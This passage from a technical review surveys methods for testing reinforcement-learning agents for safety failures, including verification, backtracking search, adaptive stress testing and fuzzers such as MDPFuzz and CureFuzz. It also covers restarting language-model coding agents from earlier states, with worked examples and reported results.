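| 0 to 5 m/s | 1.5v | v(5 − v)/10 |
| 5 to 15 m/s | 3v − 7.5 | (v − 5)(15 − v)/10 |
| 15 to 20 m/s | 4.5v − 30 | (v − 15)(20 − v)/10 |

Every expression in the last column is zero or more over its range of speeds. The repaired car therefore never crashes from any state in which it could still stop, however long the episode lasts. These three lines of algebra cover infinitely many starting states, while a million random episodes could still miss a rare crash.

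This is the most favorable case for verification, and it includes more than toy examples. The 2025 competition included nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each task has a safety certificate, a neural network that marks out the safe set. The benchmark combines the certificate, the policy and the physics into one network, and the verifier checks the conditions over the whole bounded state space rather than around a few sample states.

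A suitable set is hard to find. For the car it follows from a formula for stopping distance, but few simulators have such a formula, so researchers often train a neural network as the certificate. As Marzari and colleagues point out, the tester then has to verify that network too. The equations of motion must also be in a form the verifier can handle. In one quadrotor benchmark, a small ReLU network approximates them. As with the simplified Cart Pole, a proof about the approximation doesn't by itself cover the original equations.

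## Searching by returning to earlier states

A search needs only a simulator that runs, whereas verification needs code or equations that a solver can handle. The searches in this section return to earlier states because starting every run from the beginning is wasteful. If a car crashes in the tenth second, its first nine seconds have already brought it close to danger, so a tester can learn more by going back a few seconds and trying something else.

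### Backtracking from a crash

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* uses a depth-first search. The search takes the first action on its list in every state until it reaches an unsafe state, then steps back one state and tries the next action. When every action from a state has failed, it marks that state as explored and steps back again. It stops when it finds a route that completes the task. The search does not use the agent under test, so one search can supply tests for many agents.

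Suppose the car with realistic brakes chooses once a second whether to coast or brake, and the search tries coasting first. The car starts at (80, 20), which means it is 80 metres from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, and it has to stop before reaching the obstacle.

1. The car coasts through (60, 20), (40, 20) and (20, 20), then crashes.
2. The search steps back to (20, 20) and brakes, which leads to (2.5, 15). Both actions crash from there, so it marks (2.5, 15) and then (20, 20) as explored.
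3. It steps back to (40, 20) and brakes, which leads to (22.5, 15). Coasting from there leads to (7.5, 15), where both actions crash.
4. It brakes from (22.5, 15) instead and reaches (10, 10). Coasting crashes, so it brakes and reaches (2.5, 5). Coasting crashes again, so it brakes and stops just as it touches the obstacle.

The successful route is the reference trace. The search records a boundary state wherever it had to turn back on this route before finding an action that worked. Here it records (40, 20), (22.5, 15), (10, 10) and (2.5, 5). The car can only just stop from each of these states, so all four are true boundary states.

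The result depends on the order in which the search tries actions. If it tried braking first, the car would stop after four seconds with 40 metres to spare. The search would never return to an earlier state, so the tester would have no boundary states to use.

Stepping back also requires a simulator that can either restore a saved state or replay the actions from the start. A replay reaches the same state only if the random events repeat too. Replaying is slow in long episodes, since stepping back from step 200 to step 199 takes another 199 steps.

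### Turning dead ends into tests

The paper builds three suites of forced-action tests from the boundary states. For the boundary state (22.5, 15), which the car reaches by coasting twice and braking once, the suites contain these tests:

| Suite | How it works | Where the agent takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Follow the reference trace to the boundary state | (22.5, 15) |
| Interval, size 1 | Also stop one step earlier and one step later | (40, 20), (22.5, 15), (10, 10) |
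| Action coverage, k = 1 | Go back one step and force each possible action | (22.5, 15), (20, 20) |

The interval suite stays on the reference trace, where the search has already found a way to succeed, but the action-coverage suite can leave it. In the last row, forcing the car to coast from 40 metres puts it at (20, 20), where no policy can avoid a crash. The crash happens after the agent takes over, so the paper's rule for discarding tests does not apply and the test would count against the agent. A tester could avoid this by dropping tests in which the agent takes over in a state the search marked as explored.

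Action coverage also requires many more tests as k grows, because it forces every combination of k actions. With five actions and k = 3, that is 125 tests for each boundary state.

### How often to repeat a random action

In a random simulator, trying an action once shows only one of its possible outcomes, so the search repeats each action. If an outcome has probability p, the chance of missing it in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see it with probability at least c, the search needs

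n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

tries. For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9 this gives 21.9, so the search repeats each action 22 times.

The paper sets p to the smallest probability of any outcome and states that this many repetitions will reveal all possible outcomes with probability at least c. This claim is too strong, because the formula gives the probability of seeing one given outcome. If an action has ten equally likely outcomes, each has a 90% chance of appearing in 22 tries, but all ten appear only about 30% of the time. Seeing all ten with 90% confidence takes 44 tries.

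The gap is wider for a whole search. Suppose a search tries 1,000 actions, each with one outcome that has a 10% probability. With 22 tries per action, it would miss about 98 of these outcomes. A 90% chance of missing none would take 87 tries per action, which is only about four times as many and still practical.

Rare outcomes are a bigger problem. It takes 2,302 tries per action to observe an outcome that has a probability of 0.001 with 90% confidence, and the tester of a black-box simulator may not know how rare the rarest outcome is. The search can wrongly label a state as bad if it misses a rare escape, or overlook a boundary state if it misses a rare crash.

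### When a skipped state looks like a dead end

The search skips states it has already visited, because otherwise it could go round in circles forever. This can also produce wrong labels, even without any randomness. Consider two states, A and B, with two actions each:

| State | Action 1 leads to | Action 2 leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | The goal |
| B | A | An unsafe state |

The search starts in A and tries action 1, which leads to B. In B, action 1 leads back to A, so the search skips it, and action 2 is unsafe. With no actions left to try in B, the search marks B as explored, returns to A and reaches the goal with action 2. It records A as a boundary state because it had to turn back from B.

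But an agent in B can return to A and then reach the goal, so B is not bad. B is the real boundary state. A isn't one, because neither of A's actions leads to a bad state. The paper's statement that its search finds only true boundary states is therefore wrong for simulators with loops.

This probably mattered little in the paper's experiments. The search for a route through Super Mario Bros. used only actions that run or jump to the right, so it could rarely return to an earlier position. The risk is greater if the tester merges similar states to speed up the search, which the paper recommends. For example, ignoring the clock would merge a state where Mario has plenty of time left with one where he has almost none. If the search fails from the state with almost no time, it will skip the one with plenty.

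A tester can fix the labels by also recording the skipped moves. The backward computation described earlier would then add B to the bad set only if both of B's actions led into that set. Since one leads to A, B would stay out.

### The Super Mario Bros. experiments

In 2022, the team used this method to test agents that had learned to play the game's first level from screen images. The agents differed in which buttons they could press. Those with the fewest actions could only run fast and jump to the right, while those with the most could also run more slowly and press up or down. The search took a few minutes on an ordinary laptop, whereas training had taken several days on a computing cluster.

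Over ten 40-step runs of each test in the simple suite, the agent with the largest action set failed about 38% of the time, and the agent with the smallest failed 10%. These rates apply only to states the search had found dangerous, so they are much higher than they would be in ordinary play.

Every suite found failures in every agent. The interval suite found some failures that the simple suite missed, at the third and fourth boundary states. The agent with the largest action set did best at the early boundary states, which it had visited most often in training. The second level was harder, and even the safest agent there failed almost every time at several boundary states.

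Ten runs can easily miss an infrequent failure, since one that occurs in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of not appearing. In one experiment, a test at a boundary state produced failures in the simple suite but none in a larger suite that contained the same test.

The team also tried to make the agents safer by rewarding progress less often, so that the penalty for losing a life counted for relatively more. The agents became less safe in all but one comparison.

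*Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to the first four levels. It defines a boundary state more loosely, as a point on the successful route to which the search had to step back. This definition includes A, so it now matches what the search records. The search took between 8 and 153 seconds per level.

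The later tests also replace 1% of the agent's actions with random ones. About a third of 40-step tests would include at least one random action. These actions take the agent to more states and show how narrowly it avoids failure, but they also mean that some failures do not result from the agent's own choices.

Tappler and colleagues then retrained the agents on examples of successful play near the states where they had failed. In the fourth level, the first round of retraining fixed most of the original failures but caused new ones elsewhere. After the second round, only one test still failed, and it did so in three of five training runs. Simply training for longer did not reliably help.

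On the third level, the agents failed almost none of the tests after the first round of retraining but still earned low rewards, because they were failing at a point that the tests did not cover.

Pranger and colleagues similarly criticize search-based tests in general because passing a test gives no assurance about untested states. They instead assume that the agent takes the worst possible action in every untested state, then calculate how safe it would still be. If the tester has confirmed that the agent brakes in all four of the car's boundary states, an agent that starts at (40, 20) must stop in time, whatever it would do elsewhere. The calculation needs the same complete model of the environment as their ranking of states.

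### A second agent that looks for failures

In adaptive stress testing, the tested agent chooses all its own actions, while a second agent chooses disturbances such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or the movements of other traffic. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use reinforcement learning to train the second agent to find the most likely series of disturbances that ends in a failure.

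The second agent's reward has three parts:

- At each step, it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which is lower for unlikely disturbances.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a large bonus.
- If the run ends without one, it loses points in proportion to how far the tested agent was from failing.

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the second agent prefers the failure with the highest overall probability. Suppose a car crashes either after two gusts with a probability of 0.1 each or after one brake fault with a probability of 0.001. The gusts have a joint probability of 0.01 and score −2.3 − 2.3 = −4.6. The fault scores −6.9, so the second agent prefers the gusts.

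Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the disturbances it has tried. The search starts each run from the beginning and follows the tree, favouring disturbances that have led to high rewards or that it has rarely tried. When a run goes beyond the tree, the search finishes it with random disturbances and uses the result to update its estimates.

Researchers tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The software was a compiled program with hidden state, so the search could not save or restore that state. The search chose a random seed for each step, and the seed determined the disturbance at that step. To return to an earlier point, it started again and replayed the same seeds up to that point.

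The search has so many seeds to choose from that it could try a new one every time and never learn which worked well, so it limits how many it tries at each point. After 100 visits to a point, it may have tried only about 25 different seeds there.

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Lee and colleagues chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble, so these are not the rates in real flights. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation given the same computing time as the search found no near collisions.

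Several of the failures were less useful because they involved a pilot first flying in the opposite direction to the system's instruction, which pilots rarely do. Some of the three-aircraft encounters were more useful. In these, conflicting messages between the aircraft led the system to give all three the same climb rate, so they never separated. The system's developers already knew about this fault and were working on it.

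A variant runs two systems side by side and rewards the second agent when one fails and the other doesn't. In 2,700 encounters, it found 28 near collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with the older system, TCAS. In the opposite comparison, it found 39 that occurred only with TCAS. If the other system doesn't fail, the failure was probably avoidable, but this isn't certain because the same seeds can produce different disturbances once the two systems behave differently.

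### Keeping an archive of promising states

The miss distance signals to the second agent when it is getting closer to a failure. Without it, the rewards can steer the agent away from failures, because a well-designed system fails only after unlikely disturbances, and the agent loses points for each of those until it finds its first failure.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020), the search does without this distance. It uses Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must make a long series of correct moves before earning anything. The algorithm keeps an archive of points it has reached, called cells, and repeats four steps:

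1. Pick a cell from the archive, favouring those with a high estimated value and few previous visits.
2. Return to it by replaying the disturbances that led there.
3. Continue from there with random disturbances.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace an old cell if the new route to it scores better or is shorter.

The original algorithm identifies a cell by a compressed version of the simulator's state. Koren and Kochenderfer assume that the state is hidden, so they identify a cell by the time step and a rounded version of the latest disturbance. This substitute is crude because it can group very different states together. For example, a pedestrian who has run towards a car for nine steps and one who has walked away from it belong to the same cell if they make a similar move at step ten. The archive then keeps only one of the two routes.

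In the experiment, a simulated car approached a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian tried to cross. The car followed a fixed set of rules rather than a learned policy. The search controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The experiment compared the search with Monte Carlo tree search and with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

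| Scenario | Reward includes distance to the pedestrian | Decisions in five seconds | Neural network | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 50 | Found failures | Found failures | Found failures |
| Medium | No | 50 | None | Found failures | Found failures |
| Hard | No | 100 | None | None | Found failures |

The medium and hard scenarios start from the same positions, so the longer series of decisions alone made the tree search fail in the hard one. But Go-Explore did not find the most likely failures; the neural network did best in the easy scenario and the tree search in the medium one. The choice of method therefore depends on whether the tester has a useful distance measure and how long the episodes are.

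Once the search has found a failure, a second phase can look for a more likely one. It trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, starting from the last step of the failed run, then from the step before, and so on back to the start. This phase found a more likely failure in every case.

The methods so far differ in what they need from a simulator:

| Method | What the search controls | How it returns to an earlier state | What the simulator must report |
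|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking search | The agent's actions | Restores the state or replays the actions | Whether the run failed or succeeded, and enough to recognise a visited state |
| Adaptive stress testing with a hidden state | A random seed for each step | Replays the seeds | Whether the run failed, the probability of each disturbance, and preferably the miss distance |
| Go-Explore version | The disturbances | Replays the disturbances | Whether the run failed and the probability of each disturbance |

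### Using people's judgement of danger

Adaptive stress testing needs a probability for each disturbance, which is hard to supply when the disturbances are other drivers' decisions. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) replaces the probability with human judgement. People labelled states from simulated drives as dangerous or safe, and a neural network learned to predict the labels. The search receives a higher reward for states that the network predicts are dangerous. When the prediction is uncertain, the reward depends more on the distance to the car in front.

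The reinforcement-learning agent under test drove on a three-lane highway. The search controlled the eight nearest cars, each of which could change lanes to the left or right, accelerate, brake or continue as before. These five actions per car give 390,625 combinations at every step.

From one of two starting positions, the median share of unsafe states in the failed runs was 32%, up from 21% with a search that used only the distance to the car in front. States were classed as unsafe under a published set of driving-safety rules. The result shows that the failed runs contained more dangerous driving, but it does not show that the search found failures more often. The other cars are also not limited to likely behaviour, so eight of them may together do something that real drivers never would.

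Du and Driggs-Campbell also tried labelling states automatically. A state counted as critical if the agent estimated that its best action was much better than an average one. This helped only slightly, and they give two examples of why. A car with others on both sides and one at a safe distance ahead has only one good action, so the state looks critical even though the car is in little danger. Just before an unavoidable crash, every action is equally bad, so the state doesn't look critical.

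The second example is a bad state, which someone testing the agent's decisions would rightly ignore. Human labels are better than differences between actions for finding dangerous situations, but worse for finding decisions that matter.

### Restarting language-model agents

Language-model agents that write code or operate computers can also fail late in a long task, and researchers now restart them from earlier states. They usually do this to complete the task, but the restarts also show where a failed run could still have succeeded. *BEAP-Agent* (2026) uses depth-first backtracking for agents that operate graphical interfaces. When a page has no untried actions left, the agent returns to the nearest earlier page that has some. This works only if the agent can undo what it did, which is impossible after sending an email, for example.

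*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is a more elaborate system that restarts coding agents from earlier states. After each turn, it saves the agent's conversation and everything on its virtual machine's disk. Restoring only the conversation would leave the agent with files and installed packages from turns no longer in that conversation. The system also bans background processes, so it never has to save the machine's memory.

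When an attempt fails, the same language model reviews it along with feedback from the task's tests. It chooses up to four restart points and writes the next turn for each. The agent then continues from there without further help. If none of these attempts passes, the model reviews all of the failures and chooses up to three more restart points.

The table shows the share of 113 long programming tasks that each of three models solved. The last column compares SPROUT's total token use with that of four fresh attempts. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes.

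| Model | One attempt | Four fresh attempts | SPROUT | SPROUT's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 92.0% | 98.2% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 78.8% | 82.3% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.5% | 68.1% | 85.8% | 46% |

The comparison favours SPROUT, because the fresh attempts received no feedback from the tests. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the share fell from 85.8% to 53.1% when the reviewer learned only that an attempt had failed. It fell to 49.6% when the agent restarted without the reviewer's suggested turn, although that version also made fewer restarts. Returning to an earlier state therefore helped little by itself. In many cases the agent could still solve the task from the restart point, but only with a hint.

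Learning from one failure before choosing the next restart also helped. With at most eight restarts per task, choosing all of them after a single review solved 76.1% of tasks, while choosing them one at a time solved 91.2% and used about 29% fewer tokens. However, restarts chosen this way cannot run in parallel.

Recognising an earlier state is harder here than in a game. Liu and colleagues checked 248 attempts for intermediate states that matched a saved one. Comparing the full history of actions and outputs found a match in only two, because details such as timestamps and temporary file names differ from run to run. Comparing the contents of all the files found a match in 91, but took 79 milliseconds per check. A faster method, which compared only a summary of the changes, found a match in 35.

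The restart point is not necessarily the agent's first mistake. Liu and colleagues describe these points only as guesses about where recovery is possible. With the 38-metre policy described earlier, restarting the car at 80 metres and braking to a stop would avoid the crash, even though the policy's only mistake comes later, at 40 metres.

To find the fault itself, a tester would also have to check the later states, as Jain and colleagues do. A coding agent has far too many possible continuations to check them all, so a few failed restarts do not prove that the task had become impossible.

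## Fuzzing and other guided choices of test cases

A fuzzer changes only the starting configuration and runs every test from the beginning, so it doesn't need to return to the middle of an episode. The difficulty is choosing which starts to try. Most fuzzers score each run, and every score is based on an assumption about where failures lie. If that assumption is wrong for a given simulator, the search can do worse than choosing starts at random.

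### The common loop

Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, introduced a fuzzer whose basic loop several later tools share. It begins with a pool of randomly chosen starting configurations, then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a case from the pool, favouring those with a high score.
2. Alter it slightly, for example by moving the car's start from 60 metres to 58.
3. Run the agent from the altered case.
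4. If the agent fails, record the case as a failure.
5. Otherwise, score the run and either add the altered case to the pool or discard it.

The fuzzer has to throw away altered cases that break the simulator's rules, such as two cars that overlap at the start.

Pang and colleagues leave the rest of the run alone because a change in the middle can produce a jump that would never happen on a real road. They also found that one bad decision rarely matters. In 1,000 simulated drives of 100 decisions each, forcing one steering decision hard to the left or right never caused a collision, and forcing half of the decisions caused collisions in only 11.5% of drives.

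### Low rewards and sensitive starts

MDPFuzz adds an altered case to the pool if the agent earned less reward from it than from the case it was made from. This works well if the reward falls gradually as the agent gets closer to failing. In Mountain Car, the agent loses one point per step until it reaches the top of the hill, and it fails if it needs more than 200 steps. A start that takes 190 steps therefore scores lower than one that takes 100 and is closer to failure.

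Every successful run in Cart Pole earns the same reward. An altered case that passes therefore never earns less than a successful original, so this rule never adds it to the pool.

A fuzzer that looks for low rewards can also select the safer of two test cases. The late-braking car from the first section earns a point for every metre it moves forward. If it starts 12 metres from the obstacle at 5 m/s, it stops at once and earns nothing. If it starts 40 metres away at 10 m/s, it stops 5 metres from the obstacle and earns 35 points. The fuzzer would choose the first start, although the second brings the car closer to a crash.

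MDPFuzz favours altering test cases with high sensitivity, which is the change in total reward divided by the size of a small random change to the starting state. If moving a car's starting position by half a metre changes its total reward by 10 points, the sensitivity is 20 points per metre. The assumption is that failures lie where small changes have large effects. This would mislead the search at a fork where a slight shift determines whether the car takes a short road or a long one, because the rewards differ greatly even though both roads may be safe.

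### Unfamiliar runs

MDPFuzz also keeps a case if its run looks different from earlier ones, much as an ordinary fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code. Comparing each new run with every earlier run would be slow. For runs of 100 driving states, this comparison took 54 seconds with 1,000 earlier runs and 157 seconds with 3,000.

MDPFuzz instead estimates how densely the earlier runs cover each part of the state space. It uses Gaussian mixtures, which approximate a distribution by adding up several bell-shaped curves. Because the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent's action depends on the current state, the density of a whole run breaks down into single steps:

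density = p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …

The tool therefore needs just two mixtures, one for single states and one for pairs of successive states. It updates them as it goes, so each comparison takes about 0.25 seconds however many runs came before. In one example, a run has a density of 0.008, which is below the threshold of 0.01, so the tool keeps the case and updates the mixtures. The same run would then have a density of 0.048, and similar runs would no longer count as unfamiliar.

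A product of this many terms is hard to use as a score. If each of 100 ratios is 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, and if each is 1.1, it is nearly 14,000. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found that most densities were close to zero or infinity. Changing the threshold from 0.01 to 1 therefore made little difference.

In 12 hours, MDPFuzz found an average of 162 failures from about 3,500 altered cases when testing a reinforcement-learning driver in CARLA. In Coop Navi, a game in which three agents must reach landmarks without colliding, it found 81 failures from about 531,000 cases. Pang and colleagues reported that the tool found fewer failures in every test when they turned off its check for unfamiliar runs.

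### The replication

Mazouni and Gotlieb could not confirm that last result. They first examined the released code and found several bugs. In Coop Navi, the tool was meant to store starting states, but the stored copies changed as the game went on, so it altered final states instead, some of which were already collisions. In BipedalWalker, about one alteration in five changed nothing. The code also lacked a proper version of the simpler fuzzer the original study used for comparison.

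They fixed the bugs and compared MDPFuzz with a version that ignored unfamiliarity and used only rewards and sensitivity. The simpler version found more failures in three of the four original tasks, all but CARLA. When they put the Coop Navi bugs back, MDPFuzz found more failures than the simpler version, as in the original paper. This suggests the bugs were present during the original experiments.

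Mazouni and Gotlieb then reimplemented both fuzzers from the published description and added three more tasks, giving each method 5,000 tests per task. The simpler fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz in all seven tasks. It found 33% more in CARLA and nearly three times as many in ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Outside CARLA, calculating the densities more than doubled the total running time. They also tried 20 settings for the mixtures, and none was consistently better than the others.

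Both fuzzers beat random testing in six of the seven tasks. In the seventh, LunarLander, all three methods found about the same number of failures. The agent failed from only about 0.5% of starts. A check of four million evenly spaced starts showed that these failures were clustered, which should have helped the fuzzers. A later experiment by Lin and colleagues with a different LunarLander agent suggests a possible reason. Many of that agent's safe landings earned low rewards, and these began in the middle of the range of starts, far from most of the failures.

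### Novelty as prediction error

The replication shows that the benefits of one way of measuring unfamiliarity did not justify its overhead, but a measure with less overhead might be worthwhile. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CureFuzz, which uses a method for encouraging agents to explore that OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* describes.

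CureFuzz measures the novelty of a run with two small neural networks that start with random weights. It keeps the first network fixed and trains the second to reproduce the first's output on every state that the runs visit. The second network's predictions become accurate for familiar kinds of state and stay poor for unfamiliar ones. A run's novelty is the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs over all its states.

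The tool combines this with two other measures to decide which case to alter next:

score = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd

The total reward is r, the novelty is i, and d is how far the final state moves when the start changes slightly. The factors α, β and γ weight the parts. He and colleagues don't report the values they used, and Lin and colleagues found that the settings in the released code differ from this formula.

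The table shows the average number of failures found in 12 hours.

| Agent under test | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driver, reinforcement learning | 120 | 295 | 46 |
| CARLA driver, trained to imitate an expert | 86 | 181 | 53 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 268 | 46 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 85 | 29 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 658 | 367 |

Novelty clearly helped CureFuzz. Calculating it took about a hundredth of a second or less per test case, compared with up to a second for MDPFuzz's densities. The comparison between the two tools is less reliable, because He and colleagues reused the released MDPFuzz code, in which Mazouni and Gotlieb found bugs.

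CureFuzz also found more varied failures, but how much more varied depends on the counting method. To measure variety, He and colleagues divided the range of each state variable into equal bins and counted the combinations of bins in which failures occurred. For the reinforcement-learning driver, with 100 bins per variable, CureFuzz found 89 kinds of failure and MDPFuzz found 30. With five bins, the counts were 10 and 9.

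Novelty measures count differences between states whether or not they matter. Suppose a driving simulator's state includes the colours of 20 houses beside the road, each in one of ten colours. There are 10²⁰ combinations, so the search could keep finding new ones without ever making the drive more dangerous.

### Stopping runs that resemble earlier ones

SeqDivFuzz, as Mazouni and Gotlieb describe it, saves time by stopping runs that it estimates are too similar to others. It trains a model before fuzzing starts, then uses it at set checkpoints to estimate whether the current run is different enough to be worth finishing. Stopping a 200-step run after 50 steps saves three quarters of the simulation time.

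This assumes that runs that look alike early on will end alike. Consider a car that approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s, needs 40 metres to stop, and decides every half second whether to brake. It brakes only when it is 49.5 metres away or closer. From 109.5 metres, it coasts in 10-metre steps to 49.5 metres, brakes and stops safely. From 109.7 metres, it coasts to 49.7 metres, which is just too far away to trigger the brakes, then coasts to 39.7 metres and crashes. The two runs stay 20 centimetres apart until the car brakes in one and not in the other. If the tool had already executed the first run, it would probably end the second run early, before the crash.

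In their 2026 benchmark, Kang and colleagues found that SeqDivFuzz was especially good at finding varied failures.

### The best case for each kind of behaviour

A fuzzer that keeps improving its highest-scoring cases may find the same fault repeatedly. Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues argue in *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing* that testers need failures that are varied as well as numerous. Their method uses quality-diversity search, which keeps good cases for many different behaviours.

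*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adapts two such algorithms. MAP-Elites divides behaviours into a grid and keeps the best case in each cell, which for a tester is the one with the lowest reward. For a car, one axis could be its top speed and the other the time at which it first brakes. A poor run at low speed is then kept even if there are much worse runs at high speed. The other algorithm, Novelty Search, looks for behaviours unlike those it has already found, whatever their reward.

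In three tasks, the approach found more failures, and more varied ones, than earlier methods. According to the study, the most important setting is the choice of behaviours. In the car's grid, for example, a crash caused by braking late on a dry road and one caused by ice can share a cell because they have the same top speed and braking time. The search then keeps only one of them to build on.

Lin and colleagues saw a similar problem when they ran MAP-Elites on Cart Pole. Once the algorithm found a failure, it concentrated on altering that case. It found many failures but missed a group in which the cart started motionless at the far left. Lin and colleagues judged that more tests would not easily have fixed this.

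### Generating cases with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into new examples that resemble its training data. *Generative Model-Based Testing on Decision-Making Policies* (2023) uses one to generate new starting configurations instead of altering old ones. In each round, the tool fine-tunes the model on a sample of test cases, generates a new batch and runs the agent on it. The tool steers the model towards cases that end in new final states.

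In the experiments by He and colleagues, the diffusion tool found more failures than MDPFuzz in four of the five tests. In Coop Navi, it found 185 failures, over twice as many as CureFuzz, but its failures were mostly near the edges of the playing area, while CureFuzz's were more spread out.

Lin and colleagues had trouble training the model, which often generated cases outside the permitted range. They moved these cases to the nearest edge, as the tool's developers advise, so the tests covered the edges heavily and the middle poorly. In Mountain Car, where the failures lie near the middle, the tool found a failure in only one of 20 attempts, at the 23,851st test. The other 19 attempts found none in 100,000 tests.

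Looking only at final states also discards most of the run. A car that brakes late and a car that skids on ice may both hit the obstacle at 10 m/s. If the state consists of distance and speed, the two crashes have the same final state, so the second doesn't count as new. Conversely, a robot that can stop anywhere in a large empty room produces a new final state in almost every run without being in any danger.

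### Predicting which episodes will fail

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* presents STARLA, a tool that learns from earlier runs what failing episodes look like. It uses a genetic search, which combines and alters cases over many generations and keeps those with the best scores. Part of the score is the probability that an episode will fail, which a random forest predicts by averaging the outputs of many decision trees.

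The forest can't easily use raw states, so STARLA first groups states with similar Q-values, which are the agent's estimates of the total reward that will follow from each action. It then represents each episode as a list of zeros and ones that show which groups the episode visited. For example, if nearly all the episodes that visit groups 4 and 9 fail, the forest gives a high probability of failure to any new episode that visits both, and the search favours that episode.

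STARLA requires an agent that provides Q-values, which many don't, so He et al. left it out of their comparison. It also requires examples of failures, which are scarce for a good agent. If an agent fails once in 1,000 episodes, 10,000 training episodes will contain about ten failures.

The method also relies on the agent's Q-values to separate dangerous states from safe ones. If a driving agent never learned that ice is slippery, it would give a car on ice the same Q-values as a car on a dry road, and the method would group both states together. The forest could not then distinguish the two roads, even though the ice causes the crash.

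### Starting where the task is hardest

The scores described so far depend on information from test runs or from the agent. Prior Random Testing, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses neither. It spreads test cases evenly and starts where a person would expect the task to be hardest. In LunarLander, that is the strongest initial push, and in Cart Pole, it is starting values at the edges of their ranges. Since the method ignores rewards, Cart Pole's constant reward can't skew its choice of test cases.

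The next case is the point farthest from all earlier ones. Suppose a test case is a single number from 0 to 1, and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next case is 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour. The one after that is 0.5, the middle of the largest gap, which is 0.2 from its nearest neighbours.

The calculation tends to choose points at the edges because a point in the middle of a gap is only half the gap's width from its neighbours, while a point at the edge of the range is the full width away. This suits tasks that are hardest at the edges, but in Mountain Car the hardest start is at the bottom of the valley, near the middle of the range. Lin and colleagues therefore flip each half of the range, replacing t with 0.5 − t in the lower half and 1.5 − t in the upper half. Both 0 and 1 become 0.5, so the search starts in the middle, and the points remain evenly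 spread.

Finding the farthest point is much harder when a test case has many numbers, so the method chooses one number at a time. Suppose the earlier cases are (0, 0), (0.1, 1), (0.3, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.3).

1. In the first dimension, the most isolated value is 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour. In the second, it is 0.75, which is 0.25 away. The first dimension has more room, so the new case starts with 1.
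2. The method keeps only the cases whose first number is closest to 1. With four cases in two dimensions, it keeps two, (0.3, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.3).
3. The second numbers of these cases are 0.5 and 0.3, so the most isolated value is now 1. The new case is (1, 1).

Without the second step, the method would have chosen (1, 0.75), avoiding the top edge because of the case (0.1, 1), even though that case is on the other side of the square.

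The method also picks a random number θ between 0 and 1 and moves the new value away from the middle of the gap by |1 − 2θ|^λ times half the gap's width. With λ = 1, the new value is equally likely to land anywhere in the gap. Lin and colleagues use λ = 20, which keeps the value within a tenth of the half-width from the middle 89% of the time. At the edges, the same formula keeps most new values close to the boundary. A tester who is more confident of having picked the right place to start can use a larger λ.

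### How many tests it took

Lin and colleagues tested four well-trained agents. Random testing had found between 56 and 226 failures in 100,000 tests of each agent. They measured the average number of tests each method needed to find its first failure, over 20 attempts.

| Method | Cart Pole | LunarLander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
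| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| MAP-Elites | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Diffusion model | 658 | 836 | Over 96,000 | 4,008 |

Prior Random Testing needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing and reduced the time by similar percentages. In Cart Pole and LunarLander, every other guided method did worse than random testing.

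The table leaves out the 2,000 successful runs that MDPFuzz and CureFuzz also received per attempt before testing began. Counting these runs, MDPFuzz's 96 tests in Mountain Car, where low rewards surround the failures, took far more simulation than Prior Random Testing's 444 tests.

In Humanoid, a simulated robot that must walk without falling, the differences between Prior Random Testing and both CureFuzz and MAP-Elites were not statistically significant. Prior Random Testing was more consistent: its slowest attempt took 1,461 tests, while the slowest for each of the other two took nearly 8,000. Lin and colleagues turned off MDPFuzz's density calculations for this robot because analysing a single case took about 553 seconds, so preparing 2,000 cases would have taken over 12 days.

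The experiment also measures only the first failure. Fuzzers are often better at finding many failures close together, because they keep altering cases near those that caused failures. Lin and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, which could mean using Prior Random Testing to find the first failure and a fuzzer to search around it.

### Blocks and scattered points

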